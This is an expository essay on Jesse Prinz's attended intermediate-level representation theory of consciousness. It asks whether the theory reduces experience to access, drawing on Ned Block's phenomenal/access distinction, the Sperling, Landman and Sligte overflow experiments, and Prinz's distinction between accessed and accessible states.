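# Is Prinz's attention theory of consciousness an access theory? Attention defined as availability to working memory

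## 1995 to 2005: Block's two kinds of consciousness and Prinz's first statement of his theory

The philosopher Jesse Prinz first set out his attended intermediate-level representation (AIR) theory of consciousness in 2000 and devoted a book to it in 2012. It is an account of why people consciously experience only some of the information that their senses deliver to the brain. Prinz holds that the perceptual states that can become conscious lie midway in the brain's processing, between isolated features such as edges and abstract categories such as "chair". These states become conscious when, and only when, the person attends to them. He identifies attention with the process that makes perceptual information available to working memory, the small short-term store that people use to keep something in mind while they think about it or act on it.

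Prinz holds that a perception is conscious when, and only when, someone attends to it, and that attending to it consists in making it available to working memory. Has he then defined experience as a kind of access? The question arises largely because of a distinction that Ned Block, then a philosopher at MIT, drew in 1995 between experience itself and the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. Block holds that the two are different and that people who confuse them draw bad conclusions. If he is right, and Prinz's theory is fundamentally a theory of access, then Prinz has explained something other than experience. But if Prinz's theory is correct, experience is much closer to access than Block allows.

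### Experience and access

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), Block calls consciousness a "mongrel" concept because the word refers to several different things. He compares it with heat in the seventeenth century, when Florentine experimenters used one word for both heat and temperature. Source A came out hotter than source B when they measured "degree of heat" by whether a source could melt paraffin, but B came out hotter when they measured it by how much ice a source could melt in a given time. More careful measurement would not have resolved the conflict, because the two tests measured different quantities.

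Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself: a state has it when there is something it is like to be in that state. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and says the best anyone can do is point to examples. His include seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and pain, as well as thoughts, desires and emotions. More contentiously, he claims that phenomenal properties are distinct from every cognitive, intentional and functional property. Cognitive properties essentially involve thought, intentional properties make a state about something, and functional properties can be defined in terms of a computer program. A philosopher who defines experience by what a state makes available to thought contradicts this claim. Block's definitions are therefore a poor test of Prinz's theory, because they already assume that such a view is false. Block partly concedes this when he remarks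 that a functionalist (someone who thinks that mental states are what they are because of what they do) could accept limited versions of many of his points.

Block uses "access consciousness" to mean the availability of a content to the rest of the mind. A state is access conscious when, because the person has it, a representation of its content is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. These three conditions are together sufficient, but the speech condition is not necessary, because Block wants to allow for access consciousness in chimpanzees and other animals without language. He gives reportability the least weight of the three, though he grants that it is often the best practical guide.

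"Poised" means ready for use. A woman who hears a clock tick may still be in an access-conscious state even if she never mentions the tick or draws any conclusion from it, so long as the content is ready for her to use. Access is also relative to a system, because whether a state is access conscious depends on what a representation of its content does, or is disposed to do, in the mind around it. A thought can therefore be accessible at noon and inaccessible at one o'clock. Block compares this to his car, which is accessible to him now but will not be later, when his wife has it, even though the car itself need not change. The feel of pain, by contrast, belongs to every pain.

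Block says that how ready information must be for use before it counts as accessible is partly a matter of choice. His main example is blindsight. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some of them guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block adopts a notion of access that excludes such guesses. "There is no right or wrong here," he writes, and he chooses this notion mainly to suit his argument about the function of consciousness. Other writers had reasoned that because blindsight patients lack consciousness of the line and also fail to use the information in planning and talking, the function of consciousness must be to put information to such use. Block replies that these patients lack access as well as (apparently) experience, and that the missing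 access is enough to explain the failure. He objects that the other writers slide from an obvious function of access to a speculative function of experience.

Block then tries to separate the two kinds of consciousness with cases. He imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X in his blind field pops into his thoughts, as the solution to a problem may. The patient says that he knows about the X but does not see it. This would be a case of access without experience. Block adds that no such patient seems to exist, and he claims only that the case is conceivable.

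Block's example of phenomenal consciousness without access is a pneumatic drill. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a deafening drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. Block says that you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Prinz has to say either that you did not experience the drill, because your attention was wholly on the conversation, or that you experienced it with some attention, which made it to some extent available to working memory. Both accounts fit what you would say at noon. The case may not count as experience without access even by Block's definition, since a noise you could report as soon as someone asked about it already seems poised for report.

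Block also describes the route that someone like Prinz would take. He writes that readers who are uncomfortable with phenomenal consciousness should look closely at access consciousness, because it is "a good candidate for a reductionist identification" with phenomenal consciousness.

### Working memory and the global workspace

Prinz defines attention in terms of working memory, a psychological notion that goes back to Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's work of 1974. Mole (2013), in *The Conscious Brain*, a review of Prinz's book of the same name, gives the wording Prinz takes from that tradition, which describes working memory as "a short term storage capacity that allows for 'executive control'". Prinz uses "executive control" to mean reporting, deliberating and the like. For example, a person can keep a telephone number in mind while looking for a pen, and can also reorder the digits, compare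 them with another number or decide not to call.

Block returned to the distinction in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), where he sets out the psychology of working memory. Working memory is active, meaning that its contents last as long as certain neurons keep firing, while long-term memory depends on changes in the neural hardware, such as the strength of synapses. Psychologists long cited George Miller's 1956 figure of seven items, give or take two, as the limit of working memory, but later work on vision puts it at about four. People can hold more by grouping items, so few Americans have trouble with the nine letters FBICIAIRS, which they can hold as three acronyms. Infants do worse than adults. When experimenters dropped graham crackers one at a time into two buckets, infants crawled to the fuller bucket if the choice was one against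 two or two against three, but chose at random between one and four. Block based his 2007 argument on the difference between this small capacity and what people seem to see, since a glance at a crowded room seems to take in many more than four things.

The global workspace is a proposed architecture that might include such a store. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have since developed it into a theory of the brain. Perceptual systems produce representations, and consumer systems use them for reporting, reasoning, evaluating, deciding and remembering. Most of these representations stay local. A few enter the workspace, which broadcasts them to all the consumer systems at once, and any of those systems can then use them without further processing. A blindsight patient's information about the line doesn't meet this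 condition, because the patient has to guess to get at it.

Dehaene and Lionel Naccache drew the boundaries more finely in 2001, in a passage that Block quotes at length. They sort the information in a nervous system into three sets. I1 is permanently inaccessible. I2 is in contact with the workspace, and attention could amplify it into consciousness. I3 is the small part of I2 that the workspace has taken up at a given moment. On their view only the contents of I3 are conscious. The other contents of I2 only seem conscious, because a person can summon any of them at will.

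This theory is attractive partly because so much processing happens without consciousness. According to The Brains Blog's *Attention, conscious experience, and working memory* (2015), a stimulus that a person does not consciously perceive can still set off reverberating activity in mid-level and high-level sensory areas, and the brain can process it as far as its conceptual meaning. Broadcast therefore looks like a reasonable candidate for what conscious perception adds. This is an inference to the best explanation, and it leaves open whether broadcast makes perception conscious or only closely follows whatever does.

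By 2007 Block was using broadcast in a global workspace as his model of access, which he had renamed "cognitive accessibility". (The philosopher Daniel Stoljar later defended the older definition, in terms of poise.) Under the 1995 definition a content has to be ready for use, whereas under the broadcast model the representation must actually be in the workspace, though the systems that use it need only be able to draw on it.

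Block also treats the workspace and working memory as the same thing. If they are, then Prinz's "available to working memory" means "available for broadcast", and his theory is close to Dehaene's. But they may not be the same. Block himself cites patients whose injuries damaged verbal working memory and spared spatial working memory, and others with the opposite pattern, which suggests that working memory consists of several linked stores. It would take further argument to show that these stores form a single system that sends each content everywhere.

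### Light, bananas and what experience consists in

Even if experience and access always go together, how they are related remains an open question. In 2007 Block asks whether the machinery of cognitive access is a causal condition of consciousness or a constitutive one, meaning part of what consciousness is. He illustrates the distinction with bananas. Light is a causal condition of a banana, because bananas need light to exist but do not contain it, while carbohydrate molecules are a constitutive condition, because they are part of what a banana is. Similarly, a steady flow of blood to the brain is causally necessary for consciousness, but nobody thinks that being conscious consists in blood flow. Block thinks activity in the upper brainstem is a more plausible candidate for part of what it is to be conscious.

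Even many experimental results cannot settle that. If every conscious perception tested in experiments turned out to be one that the subject could reason about and report, access might still be related to experience as light is to the banana, or it might be what experience consists in. The dependence could also run the other way, with experience making its contents accessible. Prinz states his theory using the phrase "when and only when", which is compatible with all three possibilities.

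In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, Prinz argues against philosophers who hold that the world around a person is literally part of that person's experience. He grants that the environment causes experiences but denies that it constitutes them. People in sensory deprivation tanks still have rich hallucinations, so at least on those occasions experience has no ingredient outside the body, and Prinz sees no reason to add one for ordinary perception. This strategy of removing the supposed ingredient and seeing whether experience survives is much harder to apply to access, because a person who has lost all access to an experience cannot say whether it is still there.

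The same paper uses "constitution" broadly, to cover "relations of identity, realization, constituency, and so on". This matters when the term is applied to Prinz's own theory. Realisation is the relation between a job and the thing that does it, as when a spring does the job of closing a door. So when Prinz says what consciousness consists in, he could mean the job of making information available, or he could mean whatever does that job in the brain. Only the first reading makes consciousness a form of access by definition.

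In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) divides the field into functionalists, who identify consciousness with a role, and physicalists, who identify it with whatever implements that role. He thinks the global workspace theory suits the functionalists. A physicalist can accept that experience brings about global accessibility and still identify experience with the biological phenomenon that produces it. In the 1995 paper, Block suggests that experience might be like the water in a hydraulic computer. The machine stops without water, but an electrical computer could run the same program without any.

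Prinz's label for his view, "neurofunctional", reflects both physicalism and functionalism. In his 2012 book he would tie attention to a particular pattern of synchronised firing among neurons, a physicalist sort of claim, while describing what attention does in the functionalist terms of availability and working memory.

### The intermediate level

The part of Prinz's theory that concerns levels of processing is older than his own work. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr divided seeing into stages. An early "primal sketch" registers changes in brightness and the edges they suggest. A "2½-D sketch" represents visible surfaces, with their slant and distance from the viewer. A 3-D model represents an object's shape independently of where the viewer stands. In 1987 the linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed that consciousness belongs to the middle of such hierarchies. Closer To Truth's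 *Jackendoff's Intermediate-Level Cognitive Representations* summarises his view as being that people are conscious neither of raw sensory data nor of the abstract ideas at the other end, and that no central observer inside the head watches the middle level.

*Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010), Prinz's essay for the National Humanities Center, explains the visual hierarchy in plain words, beginning with the primary visual cortex, V1. Cells in V1 register very local features. When someone looks at a red rose on a red tablecloth, for example, some cells respond to a short edge at a certain tilt and others to a spot of red. At this level, nothing connects the edge of one petal with the next stretch of the same edge or separates the red of the flower from the red of the tablecloth, so V1's response does not match what the person sees.

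Intermediate vision, which Prinz locates in a range of areas such as V2 through V7, combines the pieces into a curled red shape, set off from its background. The shape is a little to the right of centre and tilted towards the window, with its lower petals hidden behind the pot. The petals remain distinct from one another. The shape also depends on the point of view, so if the viewer walks round the table, it changes, the pot no longer covers the petals, and the flower leans the other way.

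High-level vision discards an object's angle, size and position in the visual field. Its representation of a rose stays the same whether the rose is seen from the door, from above or from across the table, which is useful for recognising it as a rose. But nobody ever sees a rose without an angle, size and position. In Prinz's phrase from the 2012 book, people consciously see "surfaces and shapes oriented in specific ways at various distances from us", and only the middle of the three levels represents objects in this way.

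The case for the intermediate level is persuasive for vision, though it rests heavily on introspection, with anatomy as support. It is weaker elsewhere. Mole reports that introspection also favours an intermediate level for speech, since people hear whole sentences but not the split-second voice timing that distinguishes "b" from "p". For taste, Prinz has to argue mainly from anatomy. Activity in one part of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, accompanies conscious tasting, and that part sits midway in a processing hierarchy. Prinz grants that the science does not yet show what the representations there are, or what in tasting would correspond to Marr's three sketches. For taste, then, "intermediate" describes a location in the brain more than a kind of content.

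Mole also questions what the intermediate level contributes to the theory. On a modest reading, consciousness is availability to working memory, and in humans only intermediate representations happen to be available to it. On an ambitious reading, being intermediate is part of what makes a state conscious. Against the ambitious reading, Mole cites a 1966 study in which a young man with schizophrenia said that he saw things flat, and that the picture was made up of hundreds of pieces he had to work out like a jigsaw. If experience can be that fragmentary, it seems that states below the intermediate level can be conscious. One patient's description is weak evidence, though, and a piece of a wall may still be seen as a surface from a particular viewpoint, which would make the experience intermediate. Mole prefers the modest reading, but notes that Prinz needs the ambitious one for part of his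 reply to a case of blindsight. The choice makes little difference to whether the theory is an access theory, because both readings include availability to working memory.

### Attention, from 2000 to the exact definition

Jackendoff's proposal identifies the kind of state that can be conscious, but many states of that kind are not. Mid-level sensory areas are active during unconscious perception. Patients with neglect, who ignore one side of space after brain damage, can process things there that they deny seeing, and healthy people busy with a task can miss an object in plain view. Prinz writes in his 2012 book that Jackendoff "has not identified the process by which these contents become conscious".

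In *A neurofunctional theory of visual consciousness*, Prinz (2000) proposes attention as the missing process. He uses evidence from neuropsychology, the study of what patients lose after brain damage, to support Jackendoff's level, then adds that consciousness also requires attention. He notes that high-level representations can direct attention, as when someone looking for a rose finds it. He also uses the result to argue against several rival theories, including the theory that a state is conscious when its owner has a higher-order thought about it. In the abstract, the extra condition is simply attention, and working memory does not appear in the statement of the theory.

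Five years later Prinz (2005), in *A Neurofunctional Theory of Consciousness*, organised the field around three questions, which he preferred to the "hard problem" of why physical processes should come with experience at all. The What Problem is which contents are conscious, the Where Problem is where in the brain consciousness arises, and the How Problem is how certain states come to be conscious. On the AIR theory, the contents are surfaces and shapes from a point of view, consciousness arises in the intermediate areas of the sensory systems, and states become conscious through attention. Prinz points out that the How Problem can be read in two ways. Read as "How could certain physical states possibly be experienced?", it is the hard problem again. He thinks it is also worth asking what process makes the difference between a state's being conscious and its not being so, and attention suits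 this second reading. Block's sympathisers will say that they cared about the first.

By 2005 Prinz was clearly thinking about working memory. The bibliography of his chapter from that year lists studies of working memory in macaques and pigeons and of short-term memory in bees, which suggests he expected such memory to bear on which creatures are conscious. In 2007 Block quoted Prinz as holding that consciousness arises when intermediate-level representations "are made available to working memory via attention". Block credited the sentence to the 2000 paper, although that paper's abstract gives attention as the only requirement. Prinz's fullest statement came in his 2012 book, where he identifies attention with "the processes that allow information to be encoded in working memory", the definition that later critics argue over.

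*Consciousness, Attention, and Working Memory* (2014), a critique of Prinz's theory, summarizes it in three steps. Mental states become conscious when and only when we attend to them; attention is a process by which mental states become available to working memory; so mental states are conscious when and only when they become available to working memory. The conclusion does not follow unless attention is the only such process. Otherwise, a state could become available to working memory in another way and never be conscious. Prinz's own wording avoids this problem because he identifies attention with *the* processes that allow encoding, whatever they turn out to be. But it also means that a discovery that some information gets into working memory unattended, in the ordinary sense of the word, would not by itself refute him. He could reply that the information was attended in his sense, but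 he would then also have to claim that it was conscious.

Prinz acknowledges that he uses "attention" in a technical sense. Mole quotes him as saying that other researchers may define attention differently, and that anyone who dislikes his analysis "could simply drop the term 'attention'". Without the term, the theory is that a perceptual state is conscious when and only when it is an intermediate-level representation that is available to working memory.

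On Block's 1995 definition, a content is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, action and speech. On Prinz's, a content is conscious if it is available to working memory, whose contents are then available for reasoning, action and speech. Prinz's definition therefore adds a step between a conscious state and its use. That step also requires only availability, because the definition says only that attention must *allow* encoding.

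### Broad and strict access theories

In the 2007 paper, Block discusses "metaphysical correlationists", who think that the cognitive access underlying a person's ability to report an experience is part of what constitutes the experience, so there could be no experience without it. He counts Prinz's AIR theory among these views "because of the requirement of connection to working memory".

Block's reason is too quick by his own standards. Bananas require light, but light is not part of what makes something a banana. Similarly, a theory on which experience requires a connection to working memory could treat that connection as a causal condition and not as part of the nature of experience. Prinz comes closer to Block's description in his 2012 book, where he writes that "consciousness is attention". Combined with his definition of attention, this identity claim is much stronger than a requirement.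 Even so, consciousness might be identical to a function or to a mechanism, and Block's classification doesn't distinguish the two.

It also leaves out a difference among access theories. On a broad access theory, to be conscious is to be available to thought and report. A content can be available before any system for reasoning or speech has received it. Block's 1995 definition of access would be a broad theory if it were offered as an account of experience. On a strict access theory, to be conscious is to be globally broadcast. Dehaene and Naccache hold the strict view when they limit consciousness to what the workspace has actually taken up. Broadcasting a content makes it available to thought and report, so strict theorists accept the broad theorist's condition and add the requirement of broadcast.

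Strict and broad access theories disagree about a content that working memory could encode now but has not. A strict theorist holds that it is unconscious, even if the person later insists that it was vivid. A broad theorist can count it as conscious if it is close enough to being used in thought and report. Prinz's definition mentions encoding in working memory only as something that attention allows, and it does not mention broadcast, so on its face the AIR theory could at most be a broad access theory.

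## 2007: the overflow experiments and Prinz's line between accessed and accessible states

Broad and strict access theorists disagree about information that working memory could take in but has not. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling found a way to study such information in the laboratory. Block based his 2007 argument for a gap between experience and access on Sperling's experiment and two later ones. Prinz, replying in the same journal issue, agreed that there is a gap but put it in a different place.

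### Letters and rectangles

Sperling flashed an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds and followed it with a blank field. His subjects said that they had seen all or nearly all of the letters, but they could name only about four. He then played a high, medium or low tone soon after the letters vanished to tell subjects whether to report the top, middle or bottom row. Subjects could now report all or nearly all of the letters in that row. They didn't know beforehand which row it would be, so they must still have had information about every row when the tone sounded. Block notes that it made no difference whether the letters stayed up for 15 milliseconds or 500.

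Naming letters is demanding, and a subject may forget one letter while naming another. In *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (2003), Rogier Landman and colleagues used an easier task. Subjects saw a ring of eight rectangles for half a second, then a grey screen, then a second ring in which one rectangle might have turned. A line pointed to one rectangle, and subjects had only to say whether that rectangle had turned. The line helped if it appeared at any point during the 1.6 seconds of grey, but not after the second ring appeared.

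Psychologists often express such scores as the number of items a person must be holding to achieve them. Someone who holds four of eight rectangles knows the answer on half the trials and guesses on the rest, so gets 75 per cent right. The usual formula is K = N × (h − f), where N is the number of items shown, h is the proportion of real changes the subject spots, and f is the proportion of unchanged trials on which the subject wrongly reports a change. For Landman's experiment, Block gives capacities of almost eight when the line appeared with the first ring, between six and seven when it appeared during the grey interval, and four when it appeared with the second ring.

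In *Attention and consciousness*, a review that defends Prinz's theory, De Brigard and Prinz (2010) describe what seems to be the same experiment. They credit it to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme and report 100, 88 and 60 per cent correct answers. If changes occurred on half of the trials, 88 per cent corresponds to about six of eight rectangles, which fits Block's figure, but 60 per cent corresponds to fewer than two, which does not fit his four. Block's figure for the late cue is more credible, because other experiments with late cues also arrive at about four. The order of the three conditions is the same in both accounts.

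Landman's critics objected that subjects might have remembered eight rectangles as a few larger shapes. Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, made such grouping harder by showing up to 32 rectangles and turning every rectangle except the one being tested by 90 degrees between displays. A subject who relied on the overall pattern would have reported a change every time. They also compared white rectangles on black, which leave a strong afterimage, with red rectangles on an equally bright grey, which leave a weak one.

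| When the cue appeared | Landman's 8 rectangles, items held (Block) | Same design, per cent correct (De Brigard and Prinz) | Sligte's 32 rectangles, items held (Block) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first display | almost 8 | 100 | not tested |
| 10 milliseconds after it vanished | not tested | not tested | close to 32 (white on black), about 17 (red on grey) |
| Later in the blank interval | 6 to 7 | 88 | about 16 |
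| After the second display appeared | 4 | 60 | a little over 4 |

The strong afterimage helped only with the earliest cue, and a flash of light cancelled the advantage. The same flash had no effect on what subjects still held a second later, so by then they were not relying on the retina. A fresh set of rectangles in the same positions did wipe out this later store, which Sligte and colleagues call fragile visual short-term memory. It lasted at least four seconds and held about twice as much as ordinary short-term memory, even when they replaced the rectangles with letters or horoscope signs, which are hard to group. One of their control experiments showed that turning the surrounding rectangles had made the late cue harder to use. This had inflated the difference between the two stores by about 20 per cent, but most of the difference remained.

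All three experiments measure how much information subjects can recover. To reach a conclusion about experience, Block has to add a claim about what it is like to look at the displays.

### The overflow argument

Block concludes that experience "overflows" access, meaning that we experience more than the system underlying report can take in. His argument runs as follows.

1. Before the cue appears, subjects have detailed visual representations of all or nearly all of the items.
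2. Subjects experience the items in that detail.
3. So in these experiments experience takes in at least eight items, and perhaps as many as 32.
4. Working memory, which Block equates with the global workspace, takes in about four.
5. So experience depends on machinery that is at least partly different from the machinery of working memory.

Block's opponents have to accept that the detailed representations exist, because the cue works for any item, but they can deny that subjects experience the details. In reply, Block distinguished generic from specific phenomenology ("phenomenology" is his word here for experience). Someone who looks at Landman's display has generic phenomenology if it looks to her as though there is a ring of rectangles. She has specific phenomenology if she also experiences the orientation, upright or flat, of all or most of the rectangles. Block's argument requires subjects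 to have specific phenomenology before the cue.

Block gives several reasons for thinking that subjects have it. They often say, as he says of himself, that they read the answer off a visual impression that was there all along. They look at the display for half a second in Landman's experiment and a full second in Sligte's, which is ample time to see a few rectangles clearly. If the cue turned a vague impression of rectangles into a sharp impression of one of them, someone should notice the change, but Block found no mention of it in a large literature and could not detect it himself. He calls this last point only "some evidence".

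He also appeals to an experiment without cues. Subjects saw a grid of 25 squares with dots in 12 of them and then, after a short gap, dots in another 12. They had to find the square that never held a dot, which is easy for anyone who sees the two sets as one grid. Geoffrey Loftus and David Irwin found that subjects' ratings of how whole the grid looked matched their success almost perfectly, which gives some reason to trust what people say about such displays. In a later version, the gap lasted up to five seconds and subjects were told to picture the dots they had just seen. They kept about four of the first 12 dots with a gap of a tenth of a second, but ten with a gap of a second and a half.

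Block counts those mental images as further evidence that experience can hold far more than four items. But psychologists ordinarily count a picture that someone deliberately keeps in mind to use a moment later as part of the contents of working memory. If the image held ten separate dots, the result is as much evidence against working memory's four-item limit as it is for overflow. The result doesn't show that subjects experienced ten items if they remembered the dots as a few shapes.

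Even if Block is right about specific phenomenology, experience could depend on machinery outside working memory and still have working memory as one of its parts. To exclude that possibility, Block turns to the brain. Coalitions of neurons at the back of the head compete, and the winners trigger activity at the front, where the main controls of working memory lie. He suggests that some losing coalitions are almost as strong as the winners. These strong losers might also produce experience, provided that they involve recurrent processing, the feedback from later to earlier sensory areas that Lamme takes to be the basis of experience. That would explain why people experience more than they can report. The explanation is unavailable if activity in the workspace is part of every experience.

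Block calls this an argument from the "mesh" between psychology and neuroscience. It is an inference to the best explanation of overflow, so it has no force for a critic who denies that overflow occurs.

### Two senses of "accessible"

In his earlier papers, Block argued directly from Sperling's letters that there are experiences without access. He gave this argument up in 2007 because the letters are accessible in one sense and inaccessible in another. Any letter is accessible, since the subject would have reported it if the right tone had sounded. But taking in some of the letters erases others, so the subject cannot access the identities of all of them.

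Block therefore uses Dehaene and Naccache's three sets to distinguish two senses of accessibility. A representation is accessible in the narrow sense if it is already in the workspace. It is accessible in the broad sense if it is either in the workspace or could enter it if the person attended to it. Block claims that experience overflows *narrow* accessibility.

Block rejects the broad notion as an account of experience because attention can amplify representations that everyone agrees are unconscious, and a theory that equated experience with broad accessibility would count those as conscious. He allows that someone could define a notion between the two, but says the challenge would be to do so without arbitrary stipulation.

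### Prinz's commentary

In *Accessed, accessible, and inaccessible* (2007), his commentary on Block's paper, Prinz distinguishes three kinds of state. A state is *accessed* if working memory has already encoded it, a term he thinks is clearer than Block's "narrowly accessible". A state is *accessible* if working memory could encode it but has not, and *inaccessible* if working memory cannot encode it. Prinz agrees with Block that people experience more than they access, but he denies that they experience anything inaccessible.

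Prinz explains the three grades by attention, which he thinks makes states available to working memory. Unattended states are therefore inaccessible, attended states are accessible, and encoded states are accessed. Attention does not guarantee encoding. It lets a group of neurons send signals forward to working memory, but task demands and competition from other neurons help determine which signals working memory takes up. Prinz supports this distinction between attention and encoding with studies of people who divide their attention between tasks or passively watch a film.

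Prinz's main evidence that we experience only what is accessible is a contrast between two kinds of experiment. Sperling's subjects attend to the letters, experience them vividly and fail only to identify most of them, whereas people in inattention experiments insist that they saw nothing. In an example from De Brigard and Prinz, people comparing the lengths of crossing lines miss a word or shape right where they are looking, and they often do no better than chance when guessing whether anything was there. Prinz also cites similar phenomena: neglect; extinction, in which a patient fails to see an object on one side if another competes with it on the other; and the attentional blink, in which spotting one item in a rapid series makes people miss another that follows soon after.

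Block had left open the possibility that some of these cases involve experience. One patient with extinction, known as G.K., denied seeing a face on his left, although the area of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he did report one. Prinz replies that if Block disregards such denials, he has no principled reason not to count every visual response in the brain as conscious. That reply depends on how much authority people's reports have, which was still disputed after the exchange.

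In the commentary, Prinz rejects the strict access theory, since he says that people experience things that working memory has not encoded. He also accepts an accessibility condition, writing that "consciousness depends on accessibility".

His later wording can obscure the first of these points because it sounds like Dehaene's theory. De Brigard and Prinz write that "broadcasting", brought about by attention, is probably the sufficient condition for conscious experience. But they distinguish broadcasting from encoding. On their account, perceptual representations broadcast to working memory whenever we consciously see something, but are encoded only when we notice what it is. In Dehaene's theory, the workspace does the broadcasting, and only after it has taken up the information.

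### The letter that nobody reports

Dehaene and his colleagues published their own threefold classification in 2006. A *subliminal* stimulus, such as a word hidden between visual masks, produces activity too weak to reach the workspace. A *preconscious* stimulus produces activity strong enough to reach the workspace, but it does not because the person's attention is elsewhere. A *conscious* stimulus produces activity that does reach the workspace. The preconscious class does not match Prinz's middle grade, because some preconscious states are unattended in his sense and others are attended.

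| Example | Dehaene's class | Prinz's grade | Conscious for Prinz? | Conscious on a strict access theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word hidden by masks | subliminal | inaccessible | no | no |
| A clearly visible shape that a busy person does not attend to at all | preconscious | inaccessible | no | no |
| A letter in Sperling's array that the subject attends to but does not encode | preconscious | accessible | yes | no |
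| A letter that the subject encodes and reports | conscious | accessed | yes | yes |

The two theories differ on letters that the subject attends to but never encodes. Suppose the top row of the array contains an R and the low tone sounds, so the subject reports the bottom row. By the time she has finished, she can no longer report the R. On Prinz's theory, the R was conscious, because she was attending to the whole array and working memory could have encoded the R, as it would have if the high tone had sounded. Strict theorists can say instead that the R never entered the workspace and only seemed conscious to her because she could have attended to it at any moment. Block calls this the "refrigerator light" illusion, after someone who thinks the light is always on because it is on whenever he looks.

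Block answers that people report seeing the whole array even when nobody asks them to pick out a particular item. He adds that familiar errors of judgement usually disappear once we learn about them, but this impression does not. Neither reply is decisive, because even without an experimenter's question a person can sense that they would see any letter if they looked for it, and some errors persist after we learn about them.

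Prinz's reading of the experiments requires attention to cover the whole array at once. De Brigard and Prinz say that attention spreads over the display before any cue and makes every item available. A cue during the interval then prompts working memory to encode one item from the trace it left, and a second display overwrites the traces of the others. They describe the trace as iconic memory, the very brief store that Sperling's work revealed. Sligte's results with light flashes suggest that this is the wrong store, at least after a second or so, but the explanation would work equally well with a fragile store that outlasts the afterimage. Landman's group also found that cueing the wrong rectangle before the right one did not impair performance. Selecting one item therefore leaves the others available, as De Brigard and Prinz's account requires.

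### Do people see only the gist?

David Papineau gives the simplest reply to the overflow argument in his commentary on Block's paper. Subjects experience the scene and have access to it, since they can report that it was an array of letters, but they may neither experience nor have access to most of the individual letters. If so, Block has shown that people can experience a scene without access to its items, but not that they can experience an item without access to that item. Papineau thinks people can experience the array without experiencing most of its letters because conscious seeing may always be seeing something *as* something. A photograph of an array cannot leave out the shapes of the letters, but a person may be able to recognise an array without recognising any letter in it.

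In his commentary, Robert Van Gulick similarly suggests that experience may come in degrees, and that the letters may be exactly as indeterminate in experience as they are in what the subject can report. Block agrees that an image can leave details open, as when an impressionist paints a hand without settling how many fingers it has. But he denies that the letters are indeterminate in this way, citing what subjects say and their failure to notice any sharpening when the cue arrives.

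In his commentary, Michael Tye doubts that Block's failure to find a shift is good evidence that none occurs. Tye agrees with Block that subjects see all 12 letters. But he asks his readers to look at a watch lying on a magazine, then move their attention slightly to the print beside it. The letters gain enough detail to be identified, yet Tye says there is no marked change in how things look. If small gains in detail usually go unnoticed, Block could have missed a shift that did occur.

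David Rosenthal suggests that what lasts after the display may be a conceptual record that there was an R here and a K there, and need not be an experience. Sligte's results count against this version of the objection, because new rectangles in the same positions destroyed the stored information and a flash of light did not, as one would expect of a visual record. But the results do not show that the subject experiences the record.

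These experiments matter nearly as much for Prinz as for Block. The cue shows that information about each letter's shape was still recoverable. If attention had already made that information available to working memory, but subjects experienced only "some letters", then Prinz's theory is false, because some intermediate-level representations are available to working memory without being conscious.

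Prinz could say instead that thinly spread attention makes only the gist available, and that a letter's shape becomes available when the cue draws attention to its trace. Similarly, De Brigard and Prinz say that people who catch the gist of a scene while busy with something else experience less detail because reduced attention sends less detail forward. This would protect the theory, but the unreported R would then be conscious only as a letter of some kind. The subject can report that much, so a strict theorist could accept it too. The experiments support Prinz against the strict theorist only if people experience the letters' particular shapes.

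### Does working memory hold a fixed number of items?

The overflow argument also depends on working memory having a capacity of four items, which Block describes as "slots". Some psychologists reject slots and treat visual working memory as a limited resource that a person can divide among any number of items, recording each less precisely as the number grows. If they are right, Landman's subjects may have had all eight rectangles in working memory, each poorly recorded, and still scored as if they had only four. The cue could help by letting the person concentrate the resource on one rectangle before the second display interferes. Working memory may then have taken in every item the subjects experienced, in which case there was no overflow.

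Sligte's results with the largest displays count somewhat against this. With a late cue, subjects' capacity stayed at about four as the number of rectangles rose to 32. If working memory were spread over every rectangle, a rough record might still reveal whether one had turned a long way, and measured capacity should have kept rising. How much it should rise depends on how fast precision falls as items are added, so the result does not refute every theory of this kind. Block also cites an experiment on the attentional blink in which people used a joystick to rate how visible a word had been. They rarely chose anything between the two ends of the scale, which suggests that access is all or nothing. But that experiment tested whether people saw a single word, not how precisely they could hold several things at once.

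Block's own evidence complicates the four-item limit on working memory. He reports work by Yaoda Xu and Marvin Chun, who found two systems of visual working memory. One holds about four objects however complex they are, and the other holds fewer as the objects become more complex. Both limits are low enough for Block's argument, which only needs working memory to hold less than experience does.

If working memory turns out to be a shared resource, Prinz can't sharply distinguish accessed from accessible states in these experiments, because every rectangle will have been encoded to some extent. But he can state his theory without that distinction, since it requires only that working memory be *able* to encode a state. The result would be a bigger problem for Block, because his argument compares two capacities.

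### Block's answer to the accessibility condition

In his response to the commentaries, Block argues that attention is not necessary even for accessibility. He cites an experiment by Sid Kouider and colleagues, in which people looked for a word in capitals while another word appeared in lower case. They said they were aware of the lower-case word but could hardly identify it because they were busy with their task. The word produced strong activity at the back of the head but not the usual response at the front. Dehaene's group classifies such states as preconscious. Block says these states are unattended but accessible, since a shift of attention would bring them into the workspace.

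Prinz had cited the same experiment for the opposite purpose, as a case in which people attend to something without encoding it. Kouider's subjects reported being aware of the word, which favours Prinz, because people report nothing in cases of complete inattention. The disagreement is also partly about the word "accessible". Block calls a state accessible if it *would* enter the workspace once the person attended to it, whereas Prinz calls it accessible only when attention has already made it available to working memory. Prinz's usage answers Block's worry that broad accessibility includes too much, since it excludes unconscious states that attention *could* amplify but hasn't. But it also makes "only attended states are accessible" close to true by definition, and critics later pressed him on that.

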